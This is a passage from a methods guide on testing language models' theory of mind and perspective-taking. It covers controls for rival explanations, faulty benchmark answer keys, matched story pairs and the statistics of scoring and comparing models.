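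Event records can also help diagnose a model's errors, even if the model will never use HopTrace in practice. They work like the knowledge table for simple beliefs, except that the model must also record who knew that the others were listening. If it records the five-room call correctly but still answers "Room 5", a matched version in which Amy does hear about Room 5 can show whether the model takes her presence into account at all.

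## Ruling out other explanations

Before calling a failure perspective confusion, or a pass perspective-taking, a tester should rule out the rival explanations in this table.

| Result | Rival explanation | Control | Sign that the rival explanation is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | The model lost a fact | Ask for the fact and for who was present | It gets these wrong too |
| Failure | It missed an ordinary inference | State the inference in the text | The error disappears |
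| Failure | The text is too long | Add neutral text and keep the events the same | Control questions suffer as much as the probe |
| Failure | The answer was incomplete | Check why each response ended | The errors are mostly unfinished responses |
| Failure | The harness mislabelled the text | Inspect the raw input and rerun it with correct labels | The error disappears |
| Failure | The answer key is wrong | Work out the answer again from the events | The new answer differs from the key |
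| Failure | The model has a defensible view of who is present | Ask for its list of participants | Its answer follows from the list |
| Pass | The model remembers the story | Write a new story and change a key fact | It gives the old story's answer |
| Pass | It copies a place or picks one by position | Mention several places and vary their order | Accuracy depends on the order |
| Pass | It expects every belief to be false | Add versions in which the person saw the change | It fails these versions |
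| Pass | The answer options helped | Ask the question without options | The score falls |
| Pass | It can state a belief but not use it | Ask for an action or a message | The action ignores the belief |

### Lost facts and missed inferences

Control questions about the facts are the quickest check, but they should be about as hard as the probe. De Haan and colleagues asked five model configurations about characters' mental states and about plain facts from the same stories. The models made slightly more than twice as many errors on mental states. Because the errors fell on the same few questions, the gap may reflect how hard those questions were rather than a specific weakness in reasoning about mental states.

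A model can also recall every fact and still miss what follows from it. If a bag of popcorn is transparent, anyone who sees it can tell what is inside, whatever the label says. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed a story of this kind step by step and found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises its contents. A model that fails for this reason lacks common sense about seeing, but it may have no trouble telling one person's perspective from another's.

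In the meeting example, the tester can add the sentence "Ben did not hear Dev name Room 3." If the model now answers correctly, it had failed to infer from Ben's departure that he didn't hear the room named. If it still answers Room 3, it is much harder to attribute the answer to anything other than the omniscient error.

### Long inputs and unfinished answers

Dwyer's readers suspected that Claude mixed up speakers mainly in very long conversations. To test whether length alone causes the confusion, a tester can insert neutral text into the call, such as Dev reading out a fire-safety notice, and leave the announcements and departures as they are. The tester should then ask the probe and the control questions at several lengths. If accuracy falls equally on both, the model is losing information in general. If it falls only on the probe, length makes perspective-taking specifically harder.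 The added text shouldn't introduce other people, because it would then also be a distractor.

Long answers can also cause errors. Gong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM clustered in responses of about 8,000–10,000 characters, and that o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest. They conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on complex questions about beliefs. Hard questions also produce longer responses, which could explain the clustering but not o3's decline on the same test.

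Some of the apparent errors may be responses that were cut off before reaching an answer. Gong and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. This could be because longer reasoning had been leading the model to wrong answers, or because it had been reaching the limit before answering. Testers can distinguish these explanations by recording why each response ended and counting unfinished ones separately.

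### Inspecting the raw input

When a model appears to confuse speakers, the tester can check the exact token sequence it received in four steps.

1. Find the disputed words in the sequence and check which role marker comes before them.
2. Compare the sequence with the record of what the user typed and what the model generated.
3. Check whether the harness dropped or summarised earlier messages, since the line in which Ben leaves may no longer be there.
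4. Correct any faults and run the sequence again, several times, because a model's answer can vary between runs.

If Claude's own words appear under the user's role, the harness probably mislabelled them. If they appear under the assistant's role and Claude credits them to the user, the model made the error. The word "Human" at the start of a message, as in Young's report, doesn't show which role the message had, because a model can write that word as ordinary text inside its own turn.

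Running both the faulty and corrected versions also shows how much the label affects the model's answers. Chen and colleagues' experiment with a planted false claim suggests the effect can be large. A model that follows a wrong label isn't necessarily confused, because the label was the best evidence it had.

### Wrong answer keys

Hi-ToM contains each of its 600 questions twice, with different prompts. You et al. found that for 138 questions, the answer key lists different answers for the two copies, so at least one answer must be wrong.

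| Order | Questions | Copies with different answers | Highest possible score for a consistent model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0th | 120 | 0 | 100% |
| 1st | 120 | 0 | 100% |
| 2nd | 120 | 35 | 85% |
| 3rd | 120 | 48 | 80% |
| 4th | 120 | 55 | 77% |

The last column follows from the counts. When the answer key labels the two copies differently, a model that gives both the same answer can be right on only one of them. Even a perfect model would therefore appear to get worse as the order rises. He and colleagues' scoring rule exaggerates this decline, because a wrong label at second order also makes the third- and fourth-order answers about the same story count as wrong.

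The ceiling over the whole test is 88.5%. HopTrace, the method that searches event records, reached 87.6% with two of its models. If You and colleagues scored both copies, those models had almost no room to improve. Comparing the copies can't reveal labels that are wrong in both.

Most tests have only one copy of each question, so a tester has to check the labels by working out the answers again. You et al. did this with a program for ToMi, an older test. On second-order questions, the program's answers matched the labels for all 550 questions marked as needing theory of mind, but for only 68.0% of the 1,448 marked as not needing it. Errors in the program could explain some of the mismatches, but other researchers had already reported inconsistent labels in ToMi. Wrong labels on these easier questions are easy to miss because a tester might take a low score to mean that the model can't follow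 the story.

One FANToM item has a different kind of fault that no program would find from a list of who was present. Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there, and Elena leaves. Nina then enters and says she is back, although she hasn't been there before, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes Nina knows about the tradition.

According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know, because she was absent when he described it. In the 2026 rerun of the test, a model answered that Collin believes she does know, since he seems to take her for Elena. That reading is reasonable and arguably better than the key's. The language model that wrote the conversation probably mixed up the two names. If so, the perspective confusion was in the test rather than in the answer.

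### A different view of who is present

The Collin item supports a broader objection to these tests. The answer key assumes one interpretation of who is in the conversation, and a model may have another that is just as defensible. Its answer could then be marked wrong even though it is correct under that interpretation. This is likely to matter more in realistic conversations, where people share accounts, change their display names or speak for each other.

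The tester can check by asking the model to list the participants, when each joined and left, and whether anyone mistakes one person for another. For the Collin item, a model that says Nina knows could give one of three lists:

| What the model says about the participants | Likely explanation of its answer |
| --- | --- |
| Collin mistakes Nina for Elena | The item allows two readings |
| Nina was present when Collin described the tradition | The model lost track of who was there |
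| Nina arrived later, and Collin knows who she is | The model made an error about knowledge |

The answer is excusable only for the first list, because the text supports it. The tester should decide what counts as support before seeing the model's answers, to avoid making excuses for them afterward.

The list belongs in a separate conversation, since a follow-up question can change a model's answer. De Haan and colleagues told Claude, with thinking turned off, that Jake had put toys in a shoebox and labelled it "nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When they asked why, Claude replied "You're right to question this!" and changed its answer to toys. An explanation obtained this way is weak evidence of how the model reached its first answer.

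In a separate conversation, the model may build a different list each time. A matched pair avoids this problem. In the second version, Collin greets Nina by her own name and she doesn't say that she is back. If the model now answers that Collin thinks she is unaware, the greeting caused its original answer.

### Remembered stories and Ullman's alterations

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In one task, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Sam expects chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John thinks the cat is in the basket.

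Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made four small changes to each story, so that the original answer was no longer right. GPT-3.5 kept giving that answer. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to it when asked what the character believes or thinks. The last two columns come from a January 2026 study in which de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles, because Ullman's might have been in newer models' training data. Those columns show scores averaged over two questions per change. A perfect score is 1, and models could get half marks for nearly correct reasoning or for correcting themselves.

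| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Four thinking models, 2026 | Claude without thinking, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate (95%) | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate (98%) | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A trusted friend told Sam what is inside | Chocolate (97%) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Chocolate (87%) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Original container (94%) | 0.13 | 0.00 |
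| The cat is on the containers, not in them | Basket (97%) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mark phones John about the move | Basket (97%) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket (99%) | Not reported | Not reported |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't say it has learned 99% of multiplication, because it may have memorised the easy ones. This is a good argument against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general ability. The failures are weaker evidence of memorisation, because each story mentions only two possible contents or places, so almost any mistake will match the original answer. Adding a third place to the story would help to distinguish memorised answers from other errors.

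The wording of the question mattered too. GPT-3.5 wrongly gave 95% to chocolate when asked what Sam believes is in the transparent bag, but favoured popcorn when asked what Sam loves eating and is delighted to have found. Ullman had first reported an error on the second question as well, then traced it to an extra space in the prompt. Because an extra space can change the result, it is worth running each item with several trivial changes in format.

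The 2026 models did much better on five of the seven changes for which de Haan and colleagues give scores, and Claude did better with thinking than without. De Haan and colleagues conclude that thinking makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability. Their study can't establish this, because turning off Claude's thinking doesn't remove the effects of its training to reason. But it shows that Ullman's 2023 results no longer describe leading models.

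The zero scores on the two remaining changes may be weaker evidence about the models than they appear. De Haan and colleagues think that models fail these changes because the solution requires picturing the scene. Pi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that models miss an inference about seeing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that spelling out such implications removes many errors on Ullman's tasks.

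The item with the flower on the chest, described earlier, also has a debatable answer key. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room before the question is asked. De Haan and colleagues left that sentence out but kept the one saying the character doesn't know what happened while he was away. A model could therefore take the question to be about where Adu expects the flower to be as he walks in. Restoring the missing sentence would settle whether the models misunderstood the scene or the question.

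### Surface cues in new stories

A model can't recall the answer to a new story, but it can still get the answer from the order of the places or the choice of verb. Trott, Taylor and colleagues controlled for these cues in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tested 41 open-weight models. They used 12 stories in which one character moves another's object, each in 16 versions. The versions varied whether the owner saw the move, which place came first in the text, which came last, and whether the final sentence said where the owner "thinks" the object is or where the owner "looks for" it.

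Only 14 of the models responded reliably to whether the owner had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, with chance at 50%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models generally did better, but the largest had only 32 billion parameters, and all the models came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to each word, and this may understate what a chat model can do when it answers a question. The design is worth copying, but the figures are a poor guide to current leading models.

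Both models and people favoured the original place more when the verb was "thinks", as if the word itself suggested a mistaken belief. A model with this habit would do well on a test in which every belief is false.

Benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reprint suggest that this can happen on a large scale. On ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of ToMi, o3-mini at its highest effort got 99.5% of false-belief questions right but only 28.5% of true-belief questions. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief questions. Some of ToMi's faulty labels may have carried over into the reworded version. But even if a third of the true-belief labels were wrong, a perfect model would still score about 67%, so faulty labels are unlikely to explain all of o3-mini's failure. Testers should report true-belief and false-belief scores separately.

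Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, report two more misleading passes. A 3-billion-parameter model got 94% of nested-belief items right when the text mentioned only one colour and the model could answer by copying it. When the text mentioned two colours, the model got 28% right, below the 50% expected from choosing between them at random. On a simpler task, Qwen2.5-3B scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which colour came last.

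Answer options are another possible cue, though they don't always help. Gong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B with thinking did much better on Hi-ToM without options, apparently because, when given options, they compared them with the story instead of working out the answer. Claude Opus 5.5, however, did far better on HopToM with options. A tester who uses only one format can't tell whether it raised or lowered the score.

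### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A model could pass all of these checks and still fail to use what it knows about other people. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests are "broken" because they measure literal theory of mind, which is predicting what someone else will do, and not functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that person. We expect people who have the literal kind to have the functional kind too, but Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of language models.

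In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured regret, the points a player loses by not making the best response:

regret per round = (1/*T*) × Σ(*b<sub>t</sub>* − *r<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *b<sub>t</sub>* is what the best response would earn in round *t*, and *r<sub>t</sub>* is what the player earned. Choosing moves at random gives an average regret of 1 point per round. The table also shows the regret the player would have had if it had always made the best response to its own predictions.

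| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had used them | Actual regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted the partner almost perfectly but played little better than at random. The DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason, played well despite poor predictions. But it did badly at the same game when the partner responded to its moves, with a regret of 0.91.

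The predictions are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. The model had to continue a record in which the partner had made the same move dozens of times, which it could do by repetition alone. When the researchers posed the prediction to Mixtral as a question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%, and with step-by-step reasoning it fell to 33.5%, about the level of guessing. Part of the gap therefore comes from the difference between continuing a pattern and answering a question.

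A model can also play poorly for reasons other than misunderstanding its partner. Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when the prompt gave it the partner's actual next move. It had nothing left to infer about the partner, so it must have had trouble with the rules or with choosing a move. The same control works for the meeting. If a model writes to Ben as if he knew about Room 3, the tester can state that Ben expects Room 2 and ask for the message again. If the model still gets it wrong, its problem is with writing the message rather than working out Ben's belief.

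Riemer and colleagues suspected that the long record of past rounds was causing the difficulty, so they tried shorter prompts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, removing either the record or the table of points cut Llama 3's regret from 0.77 to between 0.2 and 0.25. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, removing the record raised its regret from 0.15 to 1.28. Deleting text removes information as well as shortening the prompt, so adding neutral text is a cleaner test.

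Riemer and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that mixing the three moves evenly is the game-theoretic solution, since no opponent can exploit it. They reply that assistants deal with people, who don't play optimally. This is convincing here, because a partner who plays Rock 100 times probably isn't trying to trick the model. Another objection is that fine-tuning would easily teach a model to win these games. They accept this, but point out that most services don't retrain a model for each user, so it has to adapt within the conversation.

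Riemer and colleagues have more difficulty with the objection that prediction is sometimes all we need. If a model only writes minutes, we need to know whether it credits each statement to the right person, and a reading test measures that. They reply that people often want a recommendation as well, and that developers use such scores to decide how much freedom to give a model. That is a good reason to add tests of behaviour, but calling a test "broken" is too strong if nobody uses its results in this way.

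Other papers also draw this distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a knowing-doing gap, *DialToM* (2026) has separate tasks for inferring mental states and forecasting how a dialogue will continue, and *EnactToM* (2026) tests functional theory of mind in embodied agents. Zhang's role-play scenes provide better support, since models that answered correctly about a character often didn't apply that answer when writing the character's lines.

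### Whether the errors share a cause

If all perspective errors had one cause, a test for one kind might predict the others. Studies of models' internal activity offer some evidence on this, mostly about belief. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025, published at ICLR 2026) describes a mechanism called a lookback. As Steele and colleagues summarise it, when asked about a character's belief, the model goes back to the action the character saw and retrieves the result.

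In July 2026, Steele and colleagues gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied small parts of a model's internal activity while it processed one text into its processing of another, and checked how the answer changed. The main results come from versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

Researchers found that one part of the model stores the cup's colour. Changing it altered answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief, so this part doesn't keep the two apart by itself. Other parts, active where the question ends, select whether the model answers with Anna's colour or the real one. Copying the activity of one of these parts from a text about another object switched the answer from one of the cup's colours to the other in every case, and never produced the other object's colour.

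The switches for belief and reality are largely separate. Removing the belief switch from OLMo-2 lowered its accuracy on questions about belief from 95.6% to zero. The models also usually gave the real colour when the question mentioned neither belief nor reality. An omniscient error could therefore occur when a model has stored Ben's room correctly but selects the real one. A model that answers "no" to "Do I believe that p?" because p is false could plausibly be making the same mistake, but Steele and colleagues didn't test either error.

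Nested beliefs may involve a similar selection problem, since You et al. traced shorter-chain errors to the event for the wrong chain. In preliminary results from Steele et al., a nested belief uses the same store as a simple belief but a different switch. Each result comes from a single model.

The evidence doesn't cover speakers and pronouns. Trinley and colleagues found that recency and stereotypes influence the choice of pronoun, and neither requires confusion about belief. None of these studies examined a model that credits its own words to the user. A direct test would locate the belief switch in one model and check whether changing it also changes the answers to "Who said that?" and "Whom does 'you' mean?" If only the answers about belief change, the errors have at least partly separate causes, and a model that scores well on one kind of probe still needs to be tested on the others.

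## Scoring the tests

Scoring starts with a table that has one row per answer and records the scene, the question, the run, the model's answer and the type of any error. A single percentage per model is not enough for most of the calculations below. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that compares models using such a table.

We can illustrate them with an imaginary test of 200 matched pairs of scenes like the call. In one scene of each pair, Ben leaves before Dev names Room 3, and in the other he stays. The text marks all results for this test as invented.

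### Lists with too many or too few names

On the call, the right answer to "Who knows it is Room 3?" is Amy, Carol and Dev. The table shows scores for five possible answers. F1, a common way to give partial credit, is twice the number of correct names given, divided by the sum of the number of names given and the number in the right answer.

| Model's answer | Wrong inclusions | Omissions | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
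| Amy, Carol, Dev | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Amy, Ben, Carol, Dev | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Amy, Carol | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Amy | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 0.00 |

Strict marking gives zero both to an answer that adds Ben, which is an omniscient error, and to "Amy" alone, which is under-reporting. F1 has a worse fault here, because a model that names everyone on every call gets 0.86 without using any information about who heard what.

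It is better to report wrong inclusions and omissions as separate rates, each divided by its own number of opportunities, as in the scheme for coding pronouns in summaries. In each scene where Ben leaves, the model should exclude him and include three other people, so 200 scenes give 200 chances for a wrong inclusion and 600 for an omission. In an invented example, the model includes Ben 54 times and omits 60 people who knew. Its wrong-inclusion rate is 54/200, or 27%, and its omission rate is 60/600, or 10%. Pooling them gives 114 mistakes in 800 decisions, or 14%, which understates the wrong-inclusion rate and overstates the omission rate.

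### Correcting for guessing

An accuracy of 75% means less on a question with two options than on one with 16. The usual correction is:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 75% on two-option questions into (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5, or 50%. With four names there are 16 possible lists, so 75% becomes 73%. The correction can therefore change comparisons between question types considerably. On FANToM in 2023, GPT-4 got 73.3% of two-choice belief questions and 37.8% of lists right. The corrected scores are about 47% and 34%, which shrinks the gap from 36 points to 13. This assumes that a guessing model would choose all 16 lists equally often.

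Models rarely guess evenly, so "chance" should be the score from always giving the best single answer, if that is higher than the score from guessing evenly. In the early addressee test, GPT-4o got 313 of 387 turns right, one more than it would have by always answering "O". With that baseline, its corrected score is (313 − 312)/(387 − 312), or 1.3%.

A corrected score can also be negative, and testers shouldn't round it up to zero. On the LOOKAWAY turns where the speaker faced the wrong person, qwen3.6 got 9.2% right with chance at 50%, which gives −82%. A guessing model would score near zero, so a score this low means the model was consistently following a misleading cue, in this case the direction the speaker was facing.

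### Matched halves and joint scores

A model that always gives the same answer gets half of a matched set right. The table shows the scores we would expect from three hypothetical models on the 200 pairs.

| Invented model | Ben stays | Ben leaves | Average | Both versions right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always names the last room | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Picks Room 2 or Room 3 at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
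| Is right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The top two models have the same average, but only one has a fixed habit. To tell them apart, readers need the separate score for each half or the share of pairs with both versions right. An average is even less useful when the two parts of a test differ in size. qwen3.6 scored 99.5% on LOOKAWAY's 200 helpful turns and 9.2% on its 120 misleading ones, for an average of 66%. With equal numbers of each, the average would have been 54%.

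The share of pairs with both versions right and FANToM's strict score are joint scores, which give credit only when every answer in a group is right. They depend on both the number of errors and how the errors are spread. Suppose a model answers five questions about each story and gets each question right for 90% of the stories (invented figures). Its joint score is 90% if all the errors fall in the same stories, but 50% if no story has more than one error.

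| Where the errors fall | Stories with all five answers right |
| --- | --- |
| All in the same stories | 90% |
| Independently of one another | 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59% |
| Never two in the same story | 50% |

A joint score of 59% can therefore come from a model that answers 90% of questions correctly. With ten questions per story and independent errors, the same model would score 35%, so joint scores are comparable only between sets with the same number of questions per story. Reports should also include the accuracy on each question. If this model's joint score is instead close to 90%, nearly all its errors are in a tenth of the stories, and the tester should check those stories for a faulty answer key before attributing the errors to the model.

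### Measuring a drop

Because the two versions of a scene are so similar, we can compare them pair by pair. The invented results for "Where does Ben think the meeting is?" are:

| | Right when Ben leaves | Wrong when Ben leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right when Ben stays** | 120 | 50 |
| **Wrong when Ben stays** | 14 | 16 |

Accuracy falls from 170/200 (85%) to 134/200 (67%), a drop of 18 points. Only 64 pairs contribute to it, the 50 that became wrong and the 14 that became right. McNemar's test asks how likely such an uneven split would be if each of the 64 were equally likely to go either way. With *b* = 50 and *c* = 14:

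χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 35² / 64 = 19.1

A value this large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 tests. Chandrahas's software uses this formula when at least 25 pairs changed, and exact coin-toss probabilities when fewer did. Al-Ratrout and colleagues used the exact version throughout. On LOOKAWAY's misleading turns, telling qwen3.6 where the speaker was facing made 55 right answers wrong and corrected no wrong ones. By chance, 55 coin tosses would all land the same way less than once in 10<sup>16</sup> tries.

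The test doesn't measure the size of the drop, so a report also needs a confidence interval. For *n* pairs, the standard error of the drop (the typical size of its chance error) is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*, which is 3.8 points here. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the drop, from 11 to 25 points.

The same method works for two models answering the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it because models tend to find the same questions hard, which makes the difference between them more precise than their separate scores suggest. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between equally variable scores halves the variance of the difference. (The paper's own worked example says a third, apparently a slip in the arithmetic.)

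A test with many error types and several models involves many comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 will look significant even if nothing differs. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Chandrahas applied it to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only total scores were available, and comparing the models question by question might have made more of the gaps significant. Still, gaps of about one point were not significant on a test far larger than any in this field.

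### Subtracting the drop on control questions

The version in which Ben leaves may simply be harder to read, which could account for part of the 18-point drop. Suppose accuracy on the control question "Which room did Dev name last?" also falls, from 96% to 91% (invented figures). Subtracting this 5-point drop leaves 13 points that the control doesn't account for. Because both drops are uncertain, the interval is wider than before, about 5 to 21 points if they vary independently.

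The subtraction is not very informative when scores start near the floor. If the probe falls from 12% to 8% and the control from 14% to 10% (also invented figures), the difference between the two drops is zero, but neither score could have fallen far. You and colleagues give the same warning about HopToM's control questions. The floor is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% on a two-choice question, so a fall from 54% to 51% there is just as uninformative. In such cases, the tester should report the four scores without the subtraction, or find easier items on which the model's score has room to fall.

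A similar problem arises when accuracy is near 100%. Falls from 95% to 90% and from 55% to 50% are both five points, but the first doubles the number of errors and the second increases it by only a ninth. If the probe and control start at very different levels, it is safer to report the error counts too.

### How precise a score is

The Wilson interval shows how much a percentage could vary by chance. For a share *p* of *n* independent answers, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

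( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For 134 right answers out of 200, the Wilson interval is 60% to 73%. The familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works for large tests but is unreliable for small ones. If a model gets 14 out of 14 right, the familiar formula gives 100% with no uncertainty, while Wilson gives 78% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against the familiar formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Similarly, a model that never confuses speakers in 50 conversations could still do so up to 7% of the time.

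Testers can also calculate in advance how many questions they need. They need about 350 questions per sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between scores of 70% and 60% in separate samples, and nearly 1,400 if the scores are 70% and 65%. Matched pairs usually require fewer.

### Why ten story plans are not 200 stories

All these intervals assume the questions are independent. HopToM has 200 certified questions at each order, but they come from ten story plans, each used 20 times with different names, settings and formats. If a model misunderstands one plan, it may get all 20 questions wrong.

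The loss of information depends on ρ, the correlation between answers from the same plan. With *m* questions per plan, *n* questions give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table shows the effect for an accuracy of 67%, using invented values of ρ.

| Correlation within a plan (ρ) | Equivalent independent questions | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 60–73% |
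| 0.3 | 30 | 49–81% |
| 1 | 10 | 37–87% |

Miller found that allowing for such correlations made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test with the same questions in several languages, and three times as large on a reading test with several questions per passage. Many published results do not account for them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40–60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

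The MoToMQA results from the section on nested beliefs show how counting reworded prompts as independent tests can change a conclusion. GPT-4 scored 93% at sixth order on 14 statements, each presented in four ways. Treating the 56 answers as independent gives an interval of 83% to 97%, just above the human score of 82%. Counting only the 14 statements widens the interval to 69% to 99%, with the human score well inside it. The second interval is more accurate, because rewording the instructions or the answer labels doesn't create a new story.

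A tester can estimate the interval without knowing ρ by resampling whole plans. A program draws ten plans at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and calculates the accuracy on all their questions. It does this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. With only ten plans, this method tends to give intervals that are too narrow. Forty plans with five versions each would be much better than ten with 20, although both make 200 questions.

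Whether this matters depends on what the tester wants to claim. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguished two meanings of a score in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a particular set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of questions like them. Someone who only wants to know which model did better on HopToM can ignore the small number of plans. But people usually want to know how a model will handle conversations outside the test, and ten plans are weak evidence about that.

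NIST also recommends a more advanced method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. It requires more assumptions but can give narrower intervals. It can also identify questions that are surprisingly hard for every AI model. In tests of nested belief, the answer key for such questions may well be wrong.

### How many runs to make

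A model may answer the same question differently each time, so its score depends on the run as well as the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measures these two kinds of variation separately, which requires several answers to each question.

Running each question more times reduces only the variation between runs. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. After about four runs, it is usually better to spend the money on new stories. The tester should average the runs for each question before calculating an interval, because asking 200 questions ten times still gives a sample of only 200 questions.

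Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Miller points out that it can change the average score and even increase the variation between questions, and some variation remains at temperature zero. Testers should use the temperature that users will have.

Averages can also make a rare error look harmless. If an assistant confuses two people in 5% of conversations and the errors are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 conversations is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. For an assistant that can send messages or delete files, this figure is more informative than "95% correct".

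### Correcting a judge model's errors

A program can check a room name or a list, but free text and role-play often need a judge model. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real errors it reports, and its specificity is the share of sound answers it accepts.

Suppose both are 91% and a model really makes a role error in 5% of conversations (invented figures). The judge finds 91% of the real errors and also reports 9% of the sound conversations:

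0.05 × 0.91 + 0.95 × 0.09 = 0.131

The measured rate is 13.1%, more than twice the true rate of 5%, and only about a third of the reported errors are real. The judge's mistakes also make improvement harder to detect. If the developer halves the true rate to 2.5%, the measured rate falls only to 11.1%.

| True error rate | Rate the judge reports |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 25.4% |
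| 50% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 74.6% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from medical screening that runs the calculation backwards:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.131 + 0.91 − 1)/0.82, or 5%. If the measured rate had been 8%, the result would have been negative. That can happen by chance or because the judge's specificity on this test is higher than the 91% the tester assumed.

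The correction needs answers that people have checked, and the number of checks limits its precision. With *r* for the measured rate, *t* for the corrected rate, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity, its variance is approximately:

[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*n*<sub>sound</sub> + *t*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*<sub>error</sub> ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

The judge rated *n* answers, and people checked *n*<sub>sound</sub> sound answers and *n*<sub>error</sub> errors. Suppose the judge rated 1,000 answers and people checked 100 of each kind. With Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples, the interval around 5% runs from zero to 11%, so we couldn't say whether the model makes this error at all. Checking 900 sound answers instead of 100 narrows the interval to about 2–8%. When errors are rare, people should mostly check sound answers, because false alarms cause most of the uncertainty.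 Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the checks.

An overall agreement rate is not enough for this correction. In their study of echoing, Shekkizhar and colleagues report that people agreed with the judge, GPT-4o, in 91.1% of cases, but they deliberately sampled equal numbers of conversations in which the judge had and had not reported echoing. The paper says that people reviewed 150 conversations, but the published percentages exactly fit 90, with 45 of each kind. On that reading, people confirmed 39 of the 45 reported cases and found two that the judge had missed among the other 45.

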